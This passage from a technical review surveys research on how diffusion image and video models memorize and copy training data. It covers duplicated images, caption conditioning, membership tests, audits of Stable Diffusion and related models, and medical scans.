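Bertrand, Gagneux and colleagues (2025) rule this out as a main cause in *On the Closed-Form of Flow Matching*. They trained flow-matching models, which are equivalent to diffusion models for this purpose, with the exact average as the target. The models still generalized, and they performed about as well as models trained the usual way, or slightly better.

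This result is less surprising given the weights in the empirical formula. Over much of the noise range, the original image has nearly all the weight, so replacing it with the weighted average barely changes the target. The target is noticeably random only at higher noise.

This does not conflict with George and colleagues' finding that fewer noise draws per image can reduce copying. They changed how many noisy versions of each image the network trained on, and therefore how much of the space around each image the training covered. Bertrand, Gagneux and colleagues changed the training target for each noisy version.

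### Inside the network

Memorization and generalization also look different inside the network. In *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analyse a two-layer denoiser in which the first layer turns an image into a list of activations and the second turns the list back into an image. When this network memorizes, its weights store individual training images. A stored image strongly activates a few units and leaves the rest nearly inactive, which they call a spiky representation. When the network generalizes, its weights capture statistics shared by many similar images, and the activity is spread more evenly over the units, which they call a balanced representation.

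They proved this only for the two-layer network but found the same contrast in full-size image generators, including text-to-image models. Each representation is a response to a particular image, so the same network could have spiky representations of a few photographs and balanced ones of all the others.

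## Duplicated images, unusual images and how often large models copy

The photographs that a large network stores individually are mostly ones that occur many times in its training set. The training loss is an average over all N training examples, so if one image occurs k times, its error counts k times:

loss = (k × error on the repeated image + sum of the errors on all other images) / N

Duplicating a training image hardly changes the optimum. In the formula for the empirical score, k copies multiply the image's weight by k, which has the same effect as reducing its squared distance from the noisy image by 2σ² ln k. For 100 copies and a noise level of 5, the reduction is 230, while the squared distance between two random CIFAR-10 images is about 1,536. Duplication matters more during training, when the network should learn the repeated image about k times sooner. Storing that image also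 lowers the loss k times as much as storing one that occurs once, which favours storing the repeated image when the network is too small to store everything.

Nasr and colleagues tested the effect of repetition on CIFAR-10 by adding images of random noise to the training set, some once and some several times. They measured how clearly the loss distinguished these images from similar ones left out of training. Some inserted images reached the maximum score after only two insertions, although the score did not rise steadily with the number of copies.

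### Searching Stable Diffusion and Imagen

In 2023, Nasr and colleagues looked for copies of Stable Diffusion 1.4's most duplicated training images, which they thought it was most likely to reproduce. They give its training set as 160 million images, presumably the curated selection from its later training stages. They compared these images using CLIP, a network that turns pictures and captions into comparable lists of numbers, and picked the 350,000 most duplicated. They then generated 500 images from each one's caption, or 175 million in all. Different starting noise normally leads to different pictures, so they suspected a stored image if at least 10 of the 500 were nearly identical.

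Their distance measure identified 94 copied training images. Inspection by eye brought the total to 109, although the paper also reports 13 additions, which would make 107. Most of the copied images occurred at least 100 times in the training set, though 100 copies are still less than one in a million of the training examples. Fifty-eight percent of the copied images were photographs of a recognizable person, and most of the others showed products, logos or posters.

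The search covered only heavily duplicated images, so it could not show whether rarer ones were also copied. The team therefore looked for unusual images too, defined as those with a large average CLIP distance to their 1,000 nearest neighbours. They tried to extract the 10,000 most unusual images in Stable Diffusion's training set and found no copies. They tried 500 in Google's Imagen and found three copies, each of an image that occurred only once, so a model can copy an image that is not repeated in its training set.

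Imagen also reproduced 23 of its 1,000 most duplicated images, or 2.3 percent. Stable Diffusion reproduced 0.03 percent of its 350,000 most duplicated images, but the top 1,000 are a much more extreme selection. The comparison of unusual images is fairer, though it rests on only three copies. Nasr and colleagues attribute the difference to Imagen's larger network, longer training and smaller dataset. Because the models differ in all three, the comparison cannot separate their effects.

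### Why the counts differ so much

The same team generated its million CIFAR-10 images with 16 models, each trained on a random half of the dataset. The images included copies of 1,280 different training images, about 2.5 percent of the dataset's 50,000. Two published models trained on the full dataset produced copies of 301 and 232 training images in a million samples each. Gu and colleagues had found no copies among 10,000 outputs of a similar model, which is compatible with these results. If each of the 301 images appeared once in the million samples, 10,000 samples would contain only about three of them, and some of those might not count as copies under the one-third rule.

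Sixteen models also yield more stored images than one model does. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (Sharma and Martiniani, 2026) explains that each model trained on a different subset has its own stored images, so a fair comparison must use the same number of models.

Even searches of the same model give very different counts. *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* (Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni, 2025) compares its own search of Stable Diffusion's first version with three earlier ones. One of these, *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (Webster, 2023), selected captions whose picture was already clear after one denoising step.

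| Search | Prompts | Images per prompt | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | 350,000 captions of the most duplicated images | 500 | 109 |
| Somepalli and colleagues, 2022 | 9,000 captions of randomly chosen images | 1 | 170 |
| Webster | 30,000 preselected captions | 500 | 153 |
| Yarkoni and colleagues | 108 product phrases | about 100 | 67 |

The searches also counted different things. Nasr and colleagues counted whole images, Somepalli and colleagues counted single objects, and Yarkoni and colleagues counted templates, which are pictures copied except for one region that varies. The number of copies per prompt depends more on these choices than on the model.

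### Ordinary prompts

Most of these searches tried to produce copies, so they overstate how often a typical user would see one. The best estimate for ordinary use is still the 1.2 percent that Somepalli and colleagues found in their 2023 test of Stable Diffusion 2.1 with real users' prompts. They searched only about 40 percent of the training images, so if every copied image occurred only once, the full set would give about 3 percent. If the copied images have duplicates, the figure would be lower, because finding any one of the duplicates was enough to detect the copy.

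Some users received a close match without asking for it. For the prompt "flower made of fire, black background, art by artgerm", the output matched a picture of orchids whose caption mentioned neither fire nor the artist.

Yarkoni and colleagues found more cases of this kind with very plain prompts. Shops that print designs on demand paste each design onto the same few product photographs, or templates, so the web contains many pictures that are identical except for the design. The team took 108 phrases from such shops, such as "area rug" or "unisex t-shirt", and added words like "floral" or "blue". Forty-three of the phrases produced at least one recognizable template. "Blue Unisex T-Shirt" produced the face of a real person, presumably someone who had modeled for a shop photograph. The team did not need the training data to choose these prompts, though it identified some of the copies by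 eye.

### Duplicates in LAION and simple images

Stable Diffusion's training images come from LAION, a collection of images and captions gathered automatically from the web. Webster reports that almost a third of the two billion images in LAION's English subset are near-duplicates, and that about 500 million are exact duplicate files.

Somepalli and colleagues examined a slice of 8 million entries more closely. They linked any two images with an SSCD similarity above 0.7 and kept groups of at least 250. This left about 50 groups containing 45,000 images, an average of about 900 per group. Some of the images were placeholders for broken links. The slice consisted of neighbouring entries, which often come from similar websites, so it probably contains larger groups than a random sample would.

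When prompted with captions from these groups, Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduced the pictures of some groups but not others. Version 2.1, whose developers had removed duplicates before training, reproduced almost none, though differences in captions could also explain this. Duplication clearly makes copying more likely, but it does not reliably predict which images a model will copy.

The same team fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 10,000 LAION images, making some image-caption pairs five times as likely to appear in training. Their measure of copying, the similarity score that only 5 percent of outputs exceed, rose slightly, from 0.638 to 0.663. However, the model saw the average image about 160 times even without duplicates, so extra repetition had little room to increase copying.

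Without duplicates, the images this model copied tended to be simple. Somepalli and colleagues measured complexity by the variety of pixel intensities in an image and by its size as a JPEG file. The similarity between an output and its nearest training image correlated at −0.32 with the first measure and −0.29 with the second. These correlations are very unlikely to be chance, but each accounts for only about a tenth of the variation. SSCD's false matches on simple textures may explain part of the effect.

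Some images seem easier to memorize than others, whatever the type of model. Nasr and colleagues also trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) on half of CIFAR-10. A GAN is an older kind of generator that never receives training images as input. Theirs copied 361 images, 244 of which were among the 1,280 that the diffusion models had copied. The overlap expected by chance was about 10.

### The trace of images that a model does not copy

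A model can retain information about an image without ever generating it. A membership test is meant to detect this by predicting whether a given image was in the training set. The simplest version checks whether the model's denoising loss on the image is unusually low.

Nasr and colleagues used a stronger version on CIFAR-10. They trained 16 models on random halves of the dataset, so each image was in some models' training sets but not others'. For each image, they fitted one bell curve to its losses under the models trained on it and another to its losses under the rest. To test whether a new model had trained on an image, they checked which curve better fitted the image's loss under that model. This test identified 71 percent of training images while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the others. For image classifiers trained on the same data, the corresponding detection rate is below 20 percent.

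The test worked best with moderate noise, at steps 50 to 300 of 1,000. With less noise, the model denoises any image easily, and with more noise, it fails on all of them. Averaging the loss over several noise draws and over mirrored versions of the image raised detection from 7 to 44 percent at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent.

Models leaked more about their training images as their FID improved. The share of training images detected at a 1 percent false positive rate rose from 7 percent to nearly 100 percent. But these measurements came from successive points in training, so the better models had also trained for longer. The result therefore cannot show that quality itself causes the leak.

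The CIFAR-10 images that membership tests detected most easily looked very unlike the rest of the dataset. The hardest to detect were all duplicates, because removing one copy from the training set may leave an identical one in it. Duplicated images are the easiest to extract from large models, though. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* concludes that its networks preferentially memorize typical images rather than unusual ones. This may be compatible with the membership results, because a model can have an unusually low loss on a strange image and still rarely generate anything like it unless a caption prompts it to.

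Training images are much harder to detect in large models. *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models* (2026) reports an AUC of 66 percent on Stable Diffusion 1.4, meaning that a training image scores higher than an outside image 66 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The paper also tests closed models such as DALL·E 3, but those results are hard to check because the developers keep the training sets secret.

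*Noise Aggregation Analysis Driven by Small-Noise Injection* (2025) also found its test clearly less effective on Stable Diffusion than on small models. It suggests this is because Stable Diffusion denoises a compressed version of each image and has a much larger training set. Even this weaker result may overstate how well the test works. The training images came from LAION and the outside images from COCO, so the test may partly have detected differences between the two image collections. *Real-World Benchmarks Make Membership Inference Attacks Fail on Diffusion Models* (2024) makes the general objection in its title. The claim that nearly every training image leaves a detectable trace is well supported for CIFAR-10 but not for models trained on web-scale data.

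### Audits of later image models

Webster took prompts that make Stable Diffusion 1 reproduce training images and tried them on several other models. The table leaves out a few copies that he found only by searching LAION for matching images with a different caption.

| Model | Duplicates removed before training? | Whole images copied | Templates copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | no | 71 | 45 |
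| Stable Diffusion 2 | yes | 4 | 21 |
| DeepFloyd IF | yes | 2 | 15 |
| Midjourney v4 | unknown | 2 | 8 |
| RealisticVision, fine-tuned from Stable Diffusion | no | 90 | 32 |

Models trained without duplicates produced far fewer whole-image copies, but template copies fell much less. A template can occur thousands of times in the training data without any two versions being similar enough for the filter to remove them. The counts for the later models are minimums, because finding images that only those models memorized would require other prompts. Webster tested only about 100 prompts on Midjourney, by hand.

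*MMDT* (2025), a broad benchmark of safety and trustworthiness, seems to contradict this. It finds more memorization in later versions of Stable Diffusion, and the most in version 2. However, it measures similarity partly with CLIP, which is sensitive to a picture's subject, so a model that follows captions better could score higher without copying more. More concretely, it finds that six open models reproduced the "Getty Images" watermark, while the DALL·E models and Kandinsky 3 did not.

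*The Null Is the Hard Part* (Majhi and Bagchi, 2026) is the most careful recent audit. Majhi and Bagchi point out that an output can resemble a training image just because the caption describes it well. When they ranked each image against random ones, 596 of 2,365 control images wrongly appeared to be memorized. They therefore tested suspected and control images in the same way, generating pictures from each image's own captions and measuring how similar they were to that image. They then compared the suspected images' results with the controls', using a procedure set so that, on average, no more than 5 percent of the images it flags are false alarms.

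The audit covered 61 images that earlier work had identified as memorized by Stable Diffusion 1.4. It confirmed 36 of them based on the outputs' typical similarity, and about 46 based on the most similar output, which also catches occasional copies. Only 2.1 percent of the 1,826 generated pictures were pixel-level copies, and these came from five images. Most of the others reproduced the layout.

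Memorized images also carry over to related models. RealisticVision 5.1, a descendant of Stable Diffusion 1.5, had 30 confirmed memorized images, and 29 of them were among the 36 from version 1.4. Since version 1.5 continued the training of version 1.4, the later models may have inherited these images with the parameters.

Sharma and Martiniani found that memorized pictures are unusually stable states of a model. Stable Diffusion 1.4 could rebuild some of them after noise had destroyed almost all of the image, and it produced the same pictures from different starting points without a prompt. These pictures included stock photographs, logos and two living-room scenes that Somepalli and colleagues had already traced to duplicates in LAION. A small model trained on CIFAR-10 behaved the same way.

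They also compared a known memorized photograph with a famous image that the model had apparently not stored. The prompt "Ann Graham Lotz" produced the photograph, which persisted in four of five runs after they removed the prompt. "Abbey Road album cover" produced changing pictures in the style of the cover but never the cover itself, and these pictures soon disappeared when they removed the prompt. They give no overall rate of copying, and they confirmed the Stable Diffusion matches by searching the web.

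Researchers know much less about current image generators. Even the 2026 audit uses Stable Diffusion 1.4, because that model has a public training set and a list of images verified in earlier work. Newer models would plausibly copy less often if their developers removed duplicates, but nobody outside the companies can search a secret training set for matches.

### Video models

Video models can copy the content of a training clip, its motion or both. In *Investigating Memorization in Video Diffusion Models*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) count content as copied if any generated frame has an SSCD similarity above 0.4 to a training frame. For motion, they compare how each pixel moves between frames and ignore static scenes and simple camera pans.

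They prompted four models with captions of the 500 most duplicated clips in WebVid-10M, a public collection of captioned videos. They also tested RaMViD, which takes no captions and was trained on a smaller collection.

| Model | Outputs with copied content | Outputs with copied motion |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScope | 18% | 33% |
| LaVie | 20% | 25% |
| VideoCrafter1 | 4% | 19% |
| VideoCrafter2 | 4% | 23% |
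| RaMViD | 45% | 24% |

The first four rows are close to a worst case, because the prompts came from the most duplicated clips. The threshold is also lower than the usual 0.5 or 0.6, and comparing every pair of frames gives each video many chances to match. However, some of these models also trained on private videos that Chen and colleagues could not search, so some copying may have been missed.

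When given prompts known to make image models copy, ModelScope, a video generator built on Stable Diffusion, produced videos of which 15 percent contained copied LAION images. A video generator built on an image model can therefore reproduce pictures that the image model memorized.

### Medical scans

Copying is much more common when the training set is small and specialized. Hospitals would like to protect patients by sharing synthetic scans instead of real ones, but this fails if the synthetic scans are copies. In *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data*, Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2024) trained models on four sets of scans and generated as many synthetic scans as each set contained. The ranges below cover two different models.

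| Type of scan | Training scans | Training scans copied | Generated scans that were copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary CT | 242 | 41–44% | 83–92% |
| Knee MRI | 904 | 40–48% | 76–87% |
| Brain MRI | 1,000 | 25–31% | 37–51% |
| X-ray | 10,000 | 33% | 55% |

On average, the models had memorized 37.2 percent of the training scans, and 68.7 percent of the generated scans were copies. An earlier study, *Investigating Data Memorization in 3D Latent Diffusion Models for Medical Image Synthesis* (2023), found that a model had memorized 59 percent of a small training set. The model generated four times as many scans as the training set contained, so more of the memorized scans could appear.

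These figures depend on a looser definition than the one Nasr and colleagues used. Dar and colleagues trained their own copy detector and counted a generated scan as a copy if it resembled a training scan more closely than 95 percent of the nearest real scans from a separate set did. Two radiologists examined 50 of the X-rays flagged as copies. Each judged that six were not copies, and they classed another 31 to 38 as copies with small structural differences, such as missing blood vessels. Among X-rays that the model was not trained on, the detector also matched 5.9 percent to one of 10,000 generated images. Even allowing for such errors, the rates are far above those for large text-to-image models.

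Other image generators can also memorize their training data. *Beware of diffusion models for synthesizing medical images* (2023) compares diffusion models with GANs on brain scans and chest X-rays and warns that diffusion models trained on images from few patients are likely to memorize the images. But in Dar and colleagues' experiments with three-dimensional scans, a transformer that generated compressed scans piece by piece memorized 40 to 58 percent of the training data, more than the diffusion models did. The GANs copied little, though the one for three-dimensional scans failed to produce realistic images.

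A larger training set lowers the share of patients whose scans a model memorizes, but not necessarily the number of such patients. Dar and colleagues trained X-ray models on 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 images with the same number of passes through the data. The memorized share fell from 54 to 18 percent, while the number of memorized images rose from about 2,700 to 3,500.

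## Captions and other conditioning

A model can copy an ordinary image that occurs only once in its training set if the prompt is specific enough to identify that image. A caption can act as a label unique to its image, and such labels can cause copying. Gu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model made no copies until they gave every training image its own label, after which most of its outputs were copies.

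### One caption, one target

When the model receives a caption c, the optimal denoiser averages only the training images that have this caption. Gu and colleagues derive this for class labels, and the derivation works for captions too. The training loss is a sum over captions, and the part for one caption involves no other images, so each caption has its own optimum:

D(x; σ, c) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_k x_k

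Here x₁ to x_k are the images with caption c, and their weights add up to 1. If only one image has the caption, its weight is 1 whatever the noisy image x and the noise level σ:

D(x; σ, c) = x₁

score = (x₁ − x) / σ²

Without a caption, the estimate at high noise is a blur, and generation settles on one image gradually. If a caption belongs to only one training image, the estimate is that image from the first step. The formula does not depend on the size of the dataset, so a caption that is unique among two billion has the same effect as a training set of one image.

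In the single-pixel example with training values −1 and +1, a start at −0.3 leads to −1. Suppose +1 has caption A and −1 has caption B. With caption A, the estimate is +1 at every step, and the pixel moves from the same start of −0.30 through −0.04, 0.22, 0.48 and 0.74 to 1.00.

Very little text is needed to single out an image. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) gives 2.5 billion different pairs, enough to give each of two billion images its own label. Real captions are not random, but many are long enough to be unique. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* reports only about a hundred copies from 350,000 captions given to Stable Diffusion, whereas by the formula alone the model should return the matching training image for a large share of its training captions. For a unique caption, the optimal model would return the one matching image, but how close the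 trained network comes to that optimum still depends on training time and capacity.

### Labels that say nothing about the image

Gu and colleagues compared three versions of their CIFAR-10 model. The table gives the share of outputs that were copies.

| Training images | No labels | True class labels | A separate label for each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 92% | 97% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 61% | 79% | 99.9% |
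| 5,000 | 9% | 23% | 99.7% |

In one set of experiments, a diffusion model copied about as much with random labels as with true ones, so the increase in copying did not depend on the labels describing the picture. It depended on the number of different labels. With 5,000 images, copying rose from about 10 percent with a single label to over 90 percent with 1,000 random labels. With 2,000 photographs of faces, it rose from about 20 percent to over 90 percent with 400 labels. Both of these larger label counts average five images per label.

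Ordinary class labels carry much less risk of copying because many images share each label. With ten classes and 5,000 images, each class has about 500 images. If the network had treated each class as a separate dataset, it should have copied at least as much as the unlabelled model trained on 1,000 images, which copied 92 percent. It copied 23 percent, so it must use much of what it learns about one class for the others too.

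*Beyond Sample Copying* (2026) found a similar pattern after sorting the CIFAR-10 images into more and more groups by visual similarity. As the groups became finer, the generalization gap in reconstruction error grew and moved towards higher noise levels. The effect was weaker than in the paper's simplified model, probably because a real network's predictions for different groups are not independent. The paper calls text-to-image models the extreme case of such fine conditioning.

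A small change in the captions can affect how often a model copies its training images. Gu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 400 images from Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. The share of outputs that were copies rose from 22 percent when every caption was "a picture" to 47 percent when the caption also named the class. With 1,000 images, the figures were 3 and 11 percent.

### Four kinds of caption

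In their 2023 study, Somepalli and colleagues tested captions more directly. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on Imagenette for 100,000 steps, changing only the captions:

- the same caption, "An image", for every picture
- a caption that named the class
- a description of each picture, written by the captioning model BLIP
- a random sequence of six tokens for each picture

Somepalli and colleagues then generated 4,000 images from the training captions and measured their similarity to the training images. The fixed caption led to the least copying and the descriptions to the most. Random captions led to less copying than descriptions, even though they are just as unique. They conclude that a caption is most effective at making a model reproduce a memorized image when it is both specific and related to what the image shows.

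The model with descriptive captions also had the best FID, 17.7, while the other three were between 39.8 and 47.4. The copying may partly explain this gap, since FID was computed against the training images.

The text encoder, which turns captions into numbers, was frozen in these runs. When Somepalli and colleagues trained it with the rest of the model, copying increased for all four kinds of caption, most clearly for descriptions and random tokens. Training the representations may also explain why random labels worked as well as true ones for Gu and colleagues. Their network learned a representation of each label from scratch, so training could move the labels as far apart as necessary. A frozen encoder's representation of six meaningless tokens stays fixed during training.

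### Repeating the image, the caption or both

Somepalli and colleagues also separated repeating images from repeating captions. In their experiment with fivefold repetition on 10,000 LAION images, they kept each repeated image's caption the same in one version and varied it among 20 BLIP descriptions in another.

| Training data | Similarity exceeded by 5% of outputs |
|---|---|
| No repetition | 0.638 |
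| Image repeated, captions varied | 0.576 |
| Image and caption repeated | 0.663 |

Repeating an image with varied captions led to less copying than not repeating it at all, and more repetition lowered the copying score further. When the caption stayed the same, more repetition generally raised the score, although on the LAION images it fell again beyond a factor of ten. On Imagenette, the models trained on varied captions scored below the level of similarity among the training images themselves, while the model trained on repeated captions scored above it.

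The formula for the optimum cannot explain this, so the explanation has to come from training. An image with 20 unique captions is still the only target for each of them, and a perfect model would copy it from all 20. But repeating the same pair of image and caption trains the network on that association five times as often, while varied captions divide the repetitions among many associations, so the network trains less on each. The measurements during training fit this account, since the model with varied captions copied less at every stage.

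The varied captions came from BLIP, while the repeated ones were the original web captions, which often contain names and product titles. Some of the difference may therefore come from BLIP's plainer wording rather than from the variation itself.

Among the groups of duplicate images that Somepalli and colleagues found in LAION, Stable Diffusion's training data, version 1.4 of the model closely reproduced the image only when the captions within the group were also similar. Webster found that images the model copies exactly are more likely than other heavily duplicated images to share a caption with their duplicates. This helps explain why the number of duplicates alone predicts copying poorly.

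### New conditions and lost variety

Most prompts that users type never appeared in training, so it also matters how a model trained with one image per caption responds to a new caption. Kim and Lee (2026) study this case in *Memorization and Malign Generalization in Conditional Diffusion Models with Random Features*. They assume that each training image has its own unique condition and that the conditions used after training are new. Class labels satisfy neither assumption, because thousands of images share a class and users only request classes that were in the training data.

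Their network is of the kind that Bonnaire and colleagues used, with fixed random features and one trained layer. The data come from a bell curve, and the condition is a noisy or partial version of the image. For large networks and datasets, the training loss in each direction of the data is approximately

ρv / (σ² + ρv)

where v is the variance that the condition leaves unexplained. The number ρ is roughly the fraction of the training data that the network has not yet fitted. It falls as the network becomes wider relative to the dataset, but does not depend on the condition.

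If σ² = 0.02 and a network has fitted half the data (ρ = 0.5), the loss is 0.83 with a weak condition that leaves v = 0.2 and 0.27 with a strong one that leaves v = 0.015. The network would have to fit about 96 percent of the data to reach 0.27 with the weak condition. More informative conditions therefore lead to low training loss, and thus memorization, at smaller network widths.

Part of this effect is trivial. If an input nearly determines the picture, a faithful output must be close to the training image, whether or not the network has stored it. In the example with v = 0.015, even a network that has fitted no individual data (ρ = 1) has a loss of only 0.43. Kim and Lee acknowledge this but count such outputs as memorized, on the grounds that people worry about near-copies of the whole image. The trivial part does not depend on width, however, so it does not explain why their networks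 copied more as they became wider.

Given new conditions, wider networks predicted the average of the possible images more accurately, so overfitting seems benign for the average, as it often is in ordinary regression. But the variety around the average shrank below its true value, and it disappears in the limit of infinite width. Kim and Lee call this combination malign generalization.

When a diffusion model is trained to denoise, a condition appears with many different draws of noise, but the right answer is always the same image. The network can fit this only by ignoring the noisy image and relying on the condition. If it also ignores the noisy image when the condition is new, every starting noise leads to the same picture. In Kim and Lee's model, a network that ignores the noisy image for training conditions also ignores it for new ones, because the same weights determine the response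 in both cases. They point out that this need not hold for every network.

They then trained U-Nets of four widths to reconstruct 32-by-32-pixel faces from a coarser version of the same face, using 32,768 training images. Given an 8-by-8 version of a training face, the network returned copies of that face. Given an 8-by-8 version of a new face, it produced a new face that matched the input, but four attempts with different noise were nearly identical. With 2-by-2 inputs, which have only four grey values, the outputs varied for both training faces and new ones. Even the widest network copied the training face from its 2-by-2 version only 4.5 percent of the time.

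Nobody knows how much variety there should be for real faces, and an 8-by-8 picture leaves little freedom. The decrease in variety as the networks became wider is better evidence, because the correct amount is the same for every width. How far the result applies to text-to-image models is uncertain. Kim and Lee's networks receive the condition as an extra image channel, while Stable Diffusion receives its captions differently, and the theory leaves out duplicated images and guidance.

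### From prompt to picture in Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses the text encoder from CLIP, which always works with 77 positions. These hold a start marker, the tokens of the prompt, an end marker, and padding in any positions that remain. The encoder turns each position into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that depends on the tokens up to that point. Stable Diffusion uses all 77 embeddings, whereas CLIP's own training uses only the embedding of the end marker, which therefore has to summarize the whole caption.

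In version 1.4 the padding consists of more end markers, so the summary of the prompt appears many times. Kim and No (2026) argue in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* that this repetition amplifies copying. They collected 458 prompts that reliably reproduce a training image, changed some of the embeddings, and used SSCD similarity to compare the new output with the original. They removed an embedding by setting it to zero.

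| Change to the embeddings | Similarity to the original output |
|---|---|
| End marker removed | 0.95 |
| Padding replaced by copies of the end marker's embedding | 0.85 |
| Prompt tokens removed | 0.42 |
| Padding removed | 0.07 |
| End marker and padding removed | 0.04 |

Removing the padding changed the picture almost completely, while removing every word of the prompt left it partly intact. In another test, Kim and No swapped embeddings between two prompts. Swapping only the end marker had no visible effect, but swapping the padding as well changed the picture to match the other prompt.

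The experiment clearly shows that the padding carries the content of the prompt, but it is weaker evidence that padding causes memorization. A typical prompt in the collections of memorized prompts has 15 to 20 tokens, which leaves 55 to 60 positions for padding, so removing the padding removes most of the input. Prompts that do not lead to copies can be just as short. Those in Kim and No's comparison set had 5 to 40 tokens, and so contained a similar amount of padding.

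*Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2024) shows that a few trigger tokens are responsible for copying, and that changing the most important ones can stop it. Kim and No reconcile this finding with the results above by distinguishing the token from its embedding. Changing a word before encoding changes every embedding after it, including the summary in the end marker and the padding, but the word's own embedding matters little once the encoder has finished.

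The embeddings enter the denoiser through cross-attention. Each location in the image computes a score ℓ for each of the 77 embeddings and mixes them with the weights

aⱼ = exp(ℓⱼ) / (exp(ℓ₁) + … + exp(ℓ₇₇))

Repeating an embedding m times gives it the same total weight as a single copy with an attention score higher by ln m. A prompt of 15 tokens has one end marker and 60 padding positions, so the summary embedding occurs 61 times, which is equivalent to raising its score by ln 61, or about 4.1. If all the scores were equal, it would receive 79 percent of the attention. Duplicated images have the same effect in the empirical score, where k copies multiply an image's weight by k.

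Real attention is less even. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (Zhao, Triantafillou and Triantafillou, 2026) reports that the start marker receives most of it, whether or not the model copies. Among the other positions in version 1.4, the end marker received far more attention for a memorized prompt than for an ordinary one, but several other tokens often had higher peaks. For template copies in version 2.0, attention also had sharp peaks, but the end marker received no more than usual, and less in the early steps. Copying therefore does not require strong attention to the end marker.

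### What guidance adds

Classifier-free guidance exaggerates the difference between the predictions with and without the caption. Kim, Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Diffusion Models Memorize*, calculate the effect on a memorized image x*. At the first step the input is pure noise. The prediction with the caption is already close to x*, while the one without it is close to the average μ of all training images. The guided estimate is then approximately

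μ + g(x* − μ)

where g is the guidance scale, equal to 1 + w in Ho and Salimans' formula. With the common setting of g = 7.5, an average of 0.1 and a target of 0.3 give an estimate of 1.6. The first steps therefore push the noisy image much harder towards the training image than the caption alone would.

This push also affects the prediction without the caption, because both predictions start from the same noisy image at every step, and that image now contains a trace of x*. For the final output to be a copy, both predictions must end up close to x*, because guidance multiplies any remaining difference between them. If the prediction with the caption is exactly right at the last step and the other is off by 0.1, the output is off by 6.5 × 0.1 = 0.65.

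Kim and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 446 of Webster's prompts, 135 of which produced at least one close copy in 20 attempts. For these memorized prompts, the prediction with the caption started closer to the training image and moved sharply towards it in the first few steps. For the others, it typically moved away. The difference between the predictions with and without the caption rose early and then declined, and it was larger for the memorized prompts during most of the process. *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models* had already reported that the text typically contributes more to the predicted noise when the model copies a training image.

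All these runs used the same guidance scale, so they do not show how much less the model would copy without guidance. Guidance cannot be the original cause of the copying, because it starts from a caption that already leads to the training image, and because models without captions or guidance also copy when their datasets are small enough.

### Why version 2.1 copies less

Stable Diffusion 2.1 makes far fewer exact copies than version 1.4. Somepalli and colleagues attribute this to the removal of duplicates before training. Webster gives the same reason for version 2.0, whose developers had removed near-duplicates with a perceptual hash, a short code that is similar for similar pictures. Kim and No instead attribute the drop mainly to a probably accidental change in how the text encoder fills empty positions in its input. Version 2.1 uses a different encoder, OpenCLIP, which fills them with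 exclamation marks instead of end markers.

Their best evidence comes from making the same change in version 1.4. Replacing its padding with exclamation marks during generation reduced the similarity to the original output to 0.14, but the pictures still matched their prompts about as well, so the swap did not simply break the link between text and image. However, version 1.4 had learned its images with the old padding, so the test only shows that it needs that padding to retrieve them. A model trained with exclamation marks from the beginning could have linked the same images to the embeddings it received.

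Somepalli and colleagues' experiments show that the new padding does not prevent memorization when a network sees the same pairs often enough. All their fine-tuned models started from version 2.1 and kept its text encoder frozen, except in tests of the encoder itself, and these models copied readily. However, each image appeared about 160 times in the runs on 10,000 LAION images, so these runs cannot show whether the padding makes a difference when images appear much less often, as most did in the original training.

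Version 2 produces far fewer exact copies than version 1, but many template copies remain. By Kim and No's count, 86 of Webster's prompts for version 1 lead to exact copies and 219 lead to template copies. For version 2 the numbers are 4 and 215. Many of the template prompts lead to the same few templates. Webster's count of different templates fell by about half, while different exact copies almost disappeared. A filter for near-duplicates would produce this pattern, since it misses many templates. The change in padding applies to both kinds of prompt, and Kim and No do not explain why it would stop exact copies but leave so many templates.

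Removing duplicates therefore better explains most of the drop, though the padding may have contributed. The two versions differ in both their training data and their text encoder, so comparing them cannot settle the question. A direct test would be to train the same network twice on the same duplicated images, changing only the padding, but none of these studies did this.

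## Partial copies, the influence of one image, and copyright

Many outputs are partial copies of training images. Template copies are one of two common kinds, and Stable Diffusion continued to produce them after its developers removed duplicates from its training data.

### Copied objects and copied templates

An object-level copy repeats one element of a training image in an otherwise different picture. The "Getty Images" watermark that six open models reproduced is an example, because the lettering comes from the training data even when the scene behind it is new. A template copy keeps nearly all of a training image and changes one region. For example, a model might reproduce the person, pose and lighting from a shop's photograph of a T-shirt but change the print on the shirt.

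Pixel distance treats a copied object and a copied template very differently. Suppose two images differ by 0.3 wherever they don't match, on the scale that Carlini, Hayes, Nasr and colleagues use in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*. If they match only in an object that covers a tenth of the picture, the overall distance is 0.3 × √0.9, or about 0.28, far above the threshold of 0.15. If they match everywhere except in a tenth of the picture, the distance is 0.3 × √0.1, or about 0.09, and the output counts as a whole copy. In this example, the test misses a template copy only if the changed region covers more than a quarter of the picture.

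The patch mosaics that Kamb and Ganguli describe are an extreme case, since every pixel comes from some training patch. But a 3-by-3 patch of sky or straight edge occurs in many photographs, so a match of that size does not identify a source. If a large area of the mosaic consists of patches from one training image in their original arrangement, that area is an object-level copy. The size of the largest connected piece from one image therefore matters more than the total number of matching pixels.

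### Closer to the training set without copying

A model can also depend on its training set when no output contains a recognizable piece of it. Kaiser and Kollmann, in *Beyond Sample Copying*, call this structural memorization, meaning a systematic difference in how a model treats training images and unseen ones. They first measure it in the denoising error:

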